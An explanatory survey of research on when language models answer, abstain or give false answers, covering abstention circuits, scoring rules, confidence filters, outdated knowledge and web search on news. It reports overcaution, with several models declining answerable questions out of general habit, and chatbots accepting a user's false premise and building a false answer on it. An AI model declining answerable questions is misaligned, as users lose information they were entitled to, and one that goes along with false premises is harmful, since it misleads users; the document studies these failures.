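Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now several generations old, decides whether to answer a question. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent recognizable concepts. Some of these, the "can't answer" features, are active by default when a user asks a question and push the model toward saying it lacks the information. A well-known name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress this default, so the model answers, while an unknown name, Michael Batkin, leaves the default in place and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the known-name features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

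A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, one model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Recognizing his name was enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer.

A model trained on more text recognizes more names. If it has not also learned the facts that go with them, it may answer questions it would previously have declined. This could be one way for false answers to increase as models learn more. However, Anthropic examined only one model, so it did not test this across models.

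### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, 2026) looked for the components that make a model more likely to answer or abstain. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions included some about unsolved problems, future events, and passages that lacked the necessary information.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score each possible next word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score of any word that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score of any word that begins an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unknown." A positive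 margin predicts an answer, and the margin's sign matched what the models wrote 97.6% of the time.

To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each promising candidate a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They adjusted all the dials together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. They then continued the adjustment once with a pressure to turn every dial up and once with a pressure to turn every dial down. The pressure moved the dials of irrelevant components. The remaining candidates make up the circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

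Components that favor answering tended to come in earlier layers than those that favor abstaining. Even when a model abstained, the margin moved toward answering through about the first 80% of its layers, then shifted sharply toward abstaining. On more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions, this late shift was too weak and the model gave an answer, which Nguyen and colleagues call a false commitment.

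They then multiplied the output of the components that favor abstaining, to test whether a stronger correction would help. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model answered.

| Model | Normal strength | × 3 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 36.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
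| Phi-4 14B | 19.5% | 10.8% | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Ministral 3B | 25.2% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 38.0% | 24.5% | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3B | 33.7% | 22.8% | 31.6% | 33.2% |
| Llama 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 36.1% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 10.8% |

At three times the normal strength, false commitments fell by about half in the Qwen and Phi models, by 20% to 36% in the Ministral and Llama models, and by less than 10% in the Gemma models. The average fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. The models also became too cautious, declining 41.5% of answerable questions, up from 32.0%.

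Extreme amplification of the correction undid most or all of the gain in every model except Gemma. Before a layer reads the running total, the model rescales it to a standard size. At three times its normal strength, the correction is still only one part of what the model has computed about the question. At a thousand times, it is so large that rescaling shrinks everything else to almost nothing, and in most of the models the correction alone does not produce an abstention.

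The components that favor answering had a stronger effect. Amplifying them a thousandfold nearly eliminated wrong abstentions in almost every model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the tendency to answer is strong in its own right and that the tendency to abstain is a correction that is often too weak. The Gemma results fit this conclusion less well, because there the components that favor abstaining worked best when amplified the most. Amplifying a component a thousandfold also puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the results at moderate amplification are a better guide.

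The labels on the circuit's components can also be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues label a component by comparing its effect on answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that pushes toward answering on both, but more strongly on unanswerable ones, is labeled as favoring abstention. When they removed the components labeled as favoring answering, the models answered more often, not less. The models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of all test questions, and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%.

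Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own margin, and the share of answerable questions that the model declined to answer fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. This practical result does not depend on the labels. The models therefore already contained information that would have supported better decisions, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning models often detect missing information and answer anyway.

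The two accounts are hard to combine. In Anthropic's account, the model abstains by default and a familiar name overrides this. In the circuit study, the push to answer builds up first and the model corrects it late. The difference may come from the questions. A question about an unknown person has an answer that the model doesn't know, while the circuit study used questions that nobody could answer from the information available. Nguyen and colleagues did not study false answers to answerable questions, the kind that SimpleQA counts.

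### Asking twice

Users of commercial chatbots cannot read a model's internal activity, but they can ask it the same question again. A model that has learned a fact should repeat its answer, while one that is guessing will often give a different one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the SimpleQA experiment mentioned earlier, in which each of four models abstained whenever it judged that its two answers disagreed.

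Kalai and colleagues report each model's accuracy and its score with a 1-point penalty for false answers. The error rate is the accuracy minus that score, and the remaining questions are abstentions.

| Model (tested February 2026) | Accuracy, once → twice | Error rate, once → twice | Abstention rate, once → twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
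| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

GPT-5 lost 7 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided 30 false ones. Gemini 3 Pro did less well, losing 10 correct answers and avoiding 19 false ones. Claude Opus 4.5 changed least, probably because it already declined a third of the questions when asked once.

The check cannot catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, and between 9% and 20% of all questions still received a false answer. It also requires two answers and a comparison instead of one answer. Even so, the experiment shows that models released in 2025 had a usable sign of their own uncertainty but mostly did not use it when asked only once.

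### Stating the scoring rule

A model also cannot determine how serious a mistake is unless someone specifies it. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics," which state the scoring rule in the question. For example, the prompt may include a rule that abstaining earns half the credit for a correct answer, which has the same effect as a 1-point penalty for false answers.

They tested this alone and together with asking twice. The table gives scores per 100 questions, with 1 point for each correct answer and −1 for each false one.

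| Model | Plain question | Asked twice | Rule stated | Rule stated and asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and adding the second answer helped further. The models also abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, but not enough. When the penalty for a false answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models had negative scores if they answered only once, so each would have done better by declining every question.

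The rule can also make a model answer more often. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the plain SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% falsely, and declined 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues instructed it never to abstain, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% falsely. The instruction raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and the error rate by 55.9, with no change to the model. Only about 9% of the added answers were correct, so most of its abstentions had been on questions it could not answer correctly.

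The same instruction hardly affected o4-mini, which already answered nearly everything. On the plain questions, o4-mini was the more accurate of the two, at 20.6%. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had therefore scored lower on the plain questions because it was more cautious, not because it knew less.

Smaller models respond more to the wording of such rules than to the numbers in them. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. When the rule set the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'," and abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than 1 percentage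 point with that line, and slightly reduced it without the line.

A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one if its confidence in the answer is unchanged. One of the models was inconsistent in this way on 40% of the questions. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold, but their choices still barely depended on the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did make the comparison when given the probability, but not when they had to decide on their own whether to answer.

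A rise in abstention after a prompt change therefore does not show that a model has estimated how likely its answer is to be correct. The commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so the failure may be specific to small models. In everyday use, people rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training the model or checking its answers

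Developers can train a model to abstain, or leave the model as it is and add a separate program that decides which of its answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested both approaches with Qwen3-14B in October 2026, using thresholds of 65% and 85%.

The first approach was reinforcement learning with a penalty for false answers. The researchers tested four versions, which differed in how many responses they compared at once, how many thresholds each question appeared with, and whether the penalty matched the threshold in the prompt. None of these differences had a consistent effect across three training runs. Earlier experiments had found that penalizing false answers clearly helped more than rewarding only correct ones, so the uncertainty is about how to refine the method.

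The training method may explain part of the difficulty. Like GRPO, it scores each response relative to others for the same question. Under the scoring rule used here, a higher threshold lowers the reward for correct and false answers by the same amount. If every sampled response is an answer, the relative scores are the same at any threshold, and the model receives no signal that mistakes are now penalized more heavily. It receives that signal only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

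For the second approach, the researchers had the original model answer 2,000 training questions four times each and marked the 8,000 answers right or wrong. They trained a copy of the model, called the selector, to predict these marks. In use, the original model answers a question, the selector estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and the user sees the answer only if the estimate is above the threshold. The researchers compared the selector with a simpler filter, which prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true and adjusts the resulting confidence to match how often answers with that confidence are right.

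On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter. Of those answers, 14.5% were false with the selector and 23.0% with the filter. Across all questions, the system answered about 26% correctly with the selector, up from 16% with the filter, and about 4.5% falsely with either. More abstention alone could not have achieved this, because it would not have increased the number of correct answers. Without any filter or training, but with the threshold stated in the prompt, the model answered about 45% of the questions correctly and 34% falsely.

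The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. It still beat the filter overall, but 43% of the answers it let through were false, and it scored slightly below a system that always abstains. The researchers had trained and adjusted it only on TriviaQA. Their automatic grading made both results look somewhat worse than they were, because it rejected some correct answers worded differently from the answer key. A partial check by a human reviewer brought the NQ-Open score closer to zero but did not establish that it was above zero.

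Moon found a similar problem with a confidence filter. The filter worked well at a 50% threshold when Moon adjusted it on questions from the same collections as the test questions. It let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7% of the questions, with 82% correct. But when Moon adjusted the filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects, it did worse at a 75% threshold than always abstaining. Developers need to adjust such a filter on questions that resemble what users will ask, and they may not have them.

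Abstention learned through training can be even more fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain according to a threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered only 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered at least 93%. It had learned to abstain in response to a particular form of prompt.

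### Abstaining too much

If a model declines questions it could answer, users lose correct information. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues measured this loss in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), using 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question had one correct option, three false ones and the option "I abstain from answering." In a second version, a fourth false option replaced the correct one, so abstaining was the only right choice. Eight commercial models answered each version three times.

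The last column of the table gives the share of answers that were correct when the correct option was available, calculated from the rates that Wilcox and colleagues report.

| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed | Answers correct, correct option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | about 52% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |
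| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | about 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | about 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |

The models abstained on 0% to 63% of answerable questions, but removing the correct option raised abstention by only about 5 points on average. When the correct option was present, they chose it for about 46% of the questions on average. If those choices reflected knowledge of the findings, the models should have abstained when the correct option was removed. In most cases, they picked a false option instead. Some of the 46% were lucky guesses, but that cannot explain such a small rise in abstention.

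A model that lacked the answer would abstain in both versions, so the small rise alone does not prove that abstention is a habit. Comparing models gives stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 declined nearly half of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 6%, yet about 59% of the answers from each were correct. If Sonnet had mainly declined questions it would have gotten wrong, its remaining answers should have been more reliable than Gemini's, unless it had much less knowledge. Much of its abstention therefore looks like a general tendency to decline that had little to do with its knowledge of each question.

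ChatGPT Astra is the main exception. It abstained most often, and about 92% of the answers it gave were correct when the correct option was available, so abstaining did remove most of its errors. When no option was correct, it still chose a false one about a quarter of the time.

Language models wrote and checked the benchmark's questions, no Arctic scientist reviewed them, and some options marked false may be defensible. Only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had a statistically significant rise in abstention. Multiple-choice questions may also lead a model to pick the closest option when it would decline to answer an open question.

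*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used open questions instead. It draws people, companies, paintings and other subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and models must write a short description of each that includes three specific details. An automatic check first sorts the responses into those that describe the right subject, those that are largely wrong about it, and abstentions. The study tested 25 models from 2024 and 2025. The rates below are for this first check, which agreed with human judges about 79% of the time.

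| Model | Right subject | Largely wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 59% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22% | 22% | 56% |

Llama and Gemma described the right subject equally often, but Llama abstained far more and gave about half as many wrong descriptions. In this comparison, abstention reduced wrong descriptions without any apparent loss of right ones. With OpenAI's small models, abstention clearly reduced right descriptions too. GPT-5 mini gave 18 fewer wrong descriptions per 100 questions than GPT-4.1 mini, but 32 fewer right ones.

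GPT-oss-20B abstained more than any other model, yet about half of the descriptions it gave were wrong. GPT-5 had a low error rate while declining only a tenth of the questions, so a model that knows more can avoid much of the trade-off between abstaining and making errors. Among the larger commercial models, about 40% of the responses that passed the first check by describing the right subject still had one of the three requested details wrong or missing.

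KGHaluBench gives an abstention one point out of three. With that rule and an adjustment for difficulty, GPT-5 mini scored 49.6% and GPT-4.1 mini 48.1%. GPT-4.1 mini would be well ahead if abstentions earned nothing, and GPT-5 mini would be well ahead if wrong descriptions were heavily penalized.

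## Outdated knowledge and what web search changes

Penalties, filters and repeated questions all depend on some sign that an answer may be wrong. An outdated answer often gives no such sign, because it matches nearly all of the text the model learned from. Web search prevents many of these errors by supplying newer information. It also lets a chatbot answer questions it would otherwise have declined, and whether those answers are true depends on the pages the search finds.

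### How true answers become false

A model's stored knowledge stays fixed after training, while the world keeps changing. If 10% of the facts people ask about changed each year, about 14.6% of them (1 − 0.9^1.5) would be out of date after 18 months.

On the day its training data ended, a hypothetical model would have answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, answered 20 falsely and declined 20. Eighteen months later, about 9 of the 60 correct answers have become false. The model gives the same replies as before, so its abstention rate is still 20%, but its accuracy has fallen to about 51% and its error rate has risen to about 29%.

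The 10% is an invented figure, and real facts change at very different rates. A person's birthplace never changes, while a government may replace its justice minister twice in a year. If half the facts never change and the other half change at 20% a year, the share that is out of date after 18 months is almost the same, about 14.2%. But all the outdated facts are in the changing half, where they make up 28%. The error rate on questions about current affairs can therefore be high even when the average is low.

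### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but the model may know much less about the last months or years before that date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. In the paper's example, a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 gives tax advice based on the 2022 tax code.

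One study estimated models' effective cutoffs using about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, with one version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. It measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is low when a model gives a text a high probability, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

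Some of the models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. As expected, their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons for such gaps. First, much of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose newer releases still contain a lot of old text. The developers of FalconRW had excluded Wikipedia's own site, yet the model matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles. Second, the filters developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly, so many copies of an old article can remain and outnumber the current version.

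Those models are now old, but van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the perplexity measurement on five somewhat newer open models in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They got dates three to five years before the end of the models' training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was May 2019, although its data ran to December 2023.

The same researchers also tried a measure based on grammar. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2021 there", and checked whether a past-tense verb or a present or future one was more likely to come next. The first year for which "is" or "will" is more likely than "was" is the model's implicit present. Across 13 models without post-training, this year was off from the true cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity estimate. An early perplexity estimate therefore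 means that the old version of a page probably has more weight than the new one when they disagree, not that the model has no information about later years.

Questions about events with known dates give a more direct measure. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, which had a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The average for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff.

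Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude's first drop marks the end of an initial round of pretraining, and that Anthropic then trained it on a smaller amount of newer text. A more general cause is that people keep writing about an event for years, so less text about recent events exists when training begins. *LibEvoBench* (2026) provides evidence for this by testing models on successive versions of software libraries. Scores were flat on features that stay the same between versions. On features that change, scores fell by 4.8 points across releases that came out before the models' cutoffs, and by a further 8.3 points beyond the cutoffs. The paper attributes the decline to there being less code that used the newer versions by the time of training.

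The stated knowledge cutoffs of late-2026 models are fairly accurate. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and US financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy and recorded the month when accuracy finished falling to its lower level.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches lower level |
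|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

None of the four models ran out of knowledge before its stated cutoff. But the last column gives the end of the decline, which can begin much earlier. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy started to fall in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. (Its result is provisional, because the questions stopped a month before its release.)

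A cutoff measured on one subject may not apply to another. Pęzik and colleagues used general news to put Llama 3.3's cutoff at about October 2023. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and found that its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. The two studies also used different methods, so the gap of more than two years is only a rough comparison. Qian, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff.

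Newer models also come out sooner after their cutoffs. The four in the table came out roughly three to five months after the stated date, compared with about ten months for GPT-5. If 10% of facts change each year, about 3% to 4% are out of date when a newer model is released, compared with 8% for GPT-5. The share grows for as long as people use the model.

### What a model knows about the date

To identify facts that may be out of date, a model needs both today's date and its own knowledge cutoff. It may have either one wrong. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok 4 for its cutoff, it gave November 2023, about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its knowledge dropped off.

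A model without access to a clock tends to name a year close to the end of its training data when asked what year it is. A developer can correct this by stating the date in the prompt, but that may change little beyond the year the model names. In experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, stating a year changed the year that models named in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their choice of verb tense in only 1.7%. The models were fairly small and the test was about grammar, so the result does not show how often a model given the right date still states an outdated fact.

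When Qian and colleagues told models to answer as if it were a past date, they found a similar split between what the models said they knew and how accurately they answered. The instruction cut the share of questions on which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

### Why abstention misses outdated facts

Models are often good at declining questions about events after their cutoff. One of Pęzik and colleagues' questions asks who was fatally shot outside a New York City hotel on December 4, 2024. Text from before that day contains no answer, and the date in the question is a clue that the event may be too recent. The prompt also told models to write "I don't know" if they did not know. The table shows how often five models declined to answer questions about events after the last drop in their scores.

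| Model | Declined |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% |

The range is wide, but the top of the table shows that a model can learn to abstain on new events.

"Who is the Pope?" is harder to handle because it contains no date and its answer stayed the same for years. Francis became pope in March 2013, so a model with a cutoff in 2024 has learned from eleven years of text that names him. The singleton argument described earlier predicts false answers about facts that appear rarely in training, whereas outdated answers come from facts that appear so often that the training data justify high confidence in them.

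The remedies described earlier probably wouldn't catch this error, because they estimate how well the training text supports an answer, and the training text strongly supports "Francis". If a model gives "Francis" a probability of 99%, answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining, even with a penalty of 9 points for a false answer. The model will give the same answer if asked again. A filter trained on older trivia questions to recognize reliable answers will probably accept this one too.

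Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but some chatbots still named Francis as pope in the last days of May. Three examples appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked answers about the news. In one, ChatGPT, asked in Swedish, named Francis as the current leader of the Catholic Church and cited an irrelevant Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. In another, Gemini, asked in Dutch, also named Francis and linked to no source.

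Copilot, also answering in Dutch, named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died on April 21, 2025, citing the Dutch Wikipedia page about him. It reported his death but did not conclude that someone else must now be pope. Gemini made a similar mistake when it treated Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility, even though it cited a White House page with the correct information. New information therefore does not always override what a model learned in training.

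An outdated fact can also affect advice when the user hasn't asked for the fact itself. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter needed any intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds. It did not mention that the European Union had made this level its limit in February 2024, or that its information might be out of date. A user would doubt the advice only if they already knew the rules had changed.

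### Benchmarks that age

Most fixed benchmarks cannot detect errors caused by outdated knowledge. Some, such as SimpleQA, required questions whose answers should not change over time. Others include questions about current facts, with an answer key from the day the questions were written. If the key still lists Francis as pope, a model is marked right for answering "Francis" and wrong for answering "Leo XIV". An old answer key can therefore hide an outdated model's errors and lower the score of a better-informed one.

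*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used benchmarks of factual accuracy and found that a considerable portion of their questions had outdated answers. The paper tested mainly open models from a few families, so its results for those models may not hold for commercial ones. But the outdated answers are in the benchmarks, so they affect every model tested on them.

A frozen benchmark can also make a rise in false answers look like an improvement. The imaginary model described above gave 60 correct answers and 20 false ones at its cutoff. Suppose its developer releases a successor 18 months later without adding newer training data, and the successor scores 63 correct and 17 false on the original answer key. About 9 of those 63 answers are now out of date, so the successor actually gives about 54 correct answers and 26 false ones. False answers to users have risen from 20 to about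 26, although the benchmark shows a fall to 17.

Benchmarks can avoid this problem by replacing their questions. Li and colleagues plan to add a new set every month. A test of chatbots with web search needs even fresher questions, because search is meant to answer questions about events that the model could not have learned about in training.

### Web search on same-day news

When a chatbot searches the web, the model usually writes a search query, a search engine returns a list of pages, and software adds text from some of them to the prompt. The model then answers using this text and what it learned in training. This process, called retrieval, can fail because the search finds no useful page, because it finds a misleading one, or because the model misuses a good one.

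Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well web search works for news that was only hours old. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top articles from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions a day, 2,100 in total. Each question had five options and was about a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or the wording of a quotation. Six chatbots answered all the questions in the original language with web search on.

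Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 69.0%. These scores are from early 2026, and all of the models have since had successors. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions. Even so, the best systems on a similar test in 2022 reached only about 60%.

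To find out how much of this came from search, Suzgun and colleagues turned it off and repeated the questions from the US and Canada. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4 lost the most, going from 0.8 to 12.2 errors per day on 25 daily questions. The models still correctly answered more than half of the questions about events after their cutoffs because a random guess had a 20% chance of being right, and background knowledge often made some options more plausible than others.

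Search reduced the error rate from 39–49% to 3–11%. However, the test offered no way to decline and counted any reply without a usable answer as wrong, so it could not have shown a trade-off between abstentions and false answers.

The multiple-choice format also made the questions easier. On one day in April 2026, the researchers asked 850 paired questions with and without the options. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 70% to 71% without them. GPT-4o mini lost 22 percentage points, Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11. The share of questions not answered correctly more than doubled, from about 13% with the options to about 29% without them, although some of the latter may have been abstentions. Free responses are closer to what users see, so accuracy without the options is a better guide to everyday use.

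Even the lower figures may make the chatbots look better than they are. The BBC is a prominent source, and many other outlets cover the same stories. Claude never cited a BBC page and GPT-5 almost never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts AI companies' use of its content. Both could usually find the same facts elsewhere, but they could not do this for a story that only one small newspaper had reported.

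### When the search finds the wrong page

Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 errors from the main test by cause. Retrieval problems accounted for 71.5% of them. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had found no relevant information or not enough of it, and in another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading a page that contained the answer.

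A chatbot that finds a page with different details can give a false answer while reporting its source accurately. A BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but English-language pages gave 10% to 12%, and the chatbots answered with those figures. In other cases, they gave a figure for crude oil imports when asked about all imports, or for men who play cricket when asked about men and women. These answers cite real pages, and a user who follows the link will find the number there.

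Some of these errors are debatable. The English figure for sailors may have been correct for a different year or definition, and it counted as wrong only because the answer key came from the BBC article. The researchers also describe a question about the length of the border between India and Bangladesh, where the article's 2,500 miles conflicted with the established figure of 4,096 kilometers. They kept the article's figure as the correct answer. The classification of errors is also approximate, since the three language models that did the sorting all agreed on only 54.5% of them. But retrieval problems outnumber misreadings by enough that moderate sorting mistakes would not change which is more common.

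The Pope mistake, in which a model has newer information but still gives its old answer, was much less common. In 8.2% of errors, the chatbot overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, and in 1.8% it confused dates or gave outdated information. Gemini 3 Pro overrode its sources in 21.2% of its errors, the highest share among the chatbots tested, yet it was among the most accurate overall.

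The Hindi results are the clearest sign that search matters more than the model. Accuracy was 79.3% on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% on those from the other five services. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. With search turned off, however, they answered nearly 60% of the Hindi questions correctly, about the same share as in English, so the gap appears mainly when they search. On Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet, which suggests that search replaced local reporting with English pages on the same subject.

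The mix of topics also contributed to the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and chatbots did worse on those topics in every language. This explains only part of the difference, because Hindi accuracy was still lower than in the other languages on education questions alone. The researchers also sent all queries from servers in the United States, which may have led search engines to favor English pages.

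A separate experiment points to the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to judge more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already checked. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online. The models performed well when given a curated database of fact-checks instead. They could use the right article once they had it, but their own searches did not reliably find it.

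### Searching from a false premise

The result of a search also depends on the question. Suzgun and colleagues wrote questions about real news events from the US and Canada and changed one detail in each. For example, a news article described the group of nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked who the six survivors were, and one option was the article's description of the dead. This time there was a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

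The four chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service, but they scored between 19% and 70% on the altered questions.

| Chatbot | Accuracy on altered questions | Flagged the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The paper's abstract equates accuracy on this test with the abstention rate, so the correct response was generally the sixth option. Claude pointed out the false detail on 78 of the 100 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so on at least 32 questions it noticed the problem and still chose a wrong answer. GPT-5 went along with the false detail 64% of the time and scored close to the 16.7% expected from random choices.

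Suzgun and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which accepts the user's version of events then looks for information that fits it. Search can make the false answer more convincing by adding real names, figures and links. The test used only 100 English questions per chatbot, all deliberately misleading, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users would get such answers. The results do show that a chatbot can be over 90% accurate on well-formed questions and still make frequent errors on flawed ones.

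### When reliable sources are scarce

Without search, a cautious model asked about a recent event has little relevant information and will often say that it does not know. With search, it nearly always finds a page that mentions the subject and can write an answer from it. The effect on false answers depends on the quality of the pages, as in this invented example of 100 questions about recent events.

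| | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Search, good sources | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Search, poor sources | 40 | 60 | 0 |

With good sources, search doubles the number of false answers but also produces 85 more correct ones, so few users would want to give it up. With poor sources, accuracy still rises from 5% to 40%, but false answers increase twelvefold. The user would then have been better off with "I don't know" if a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good.

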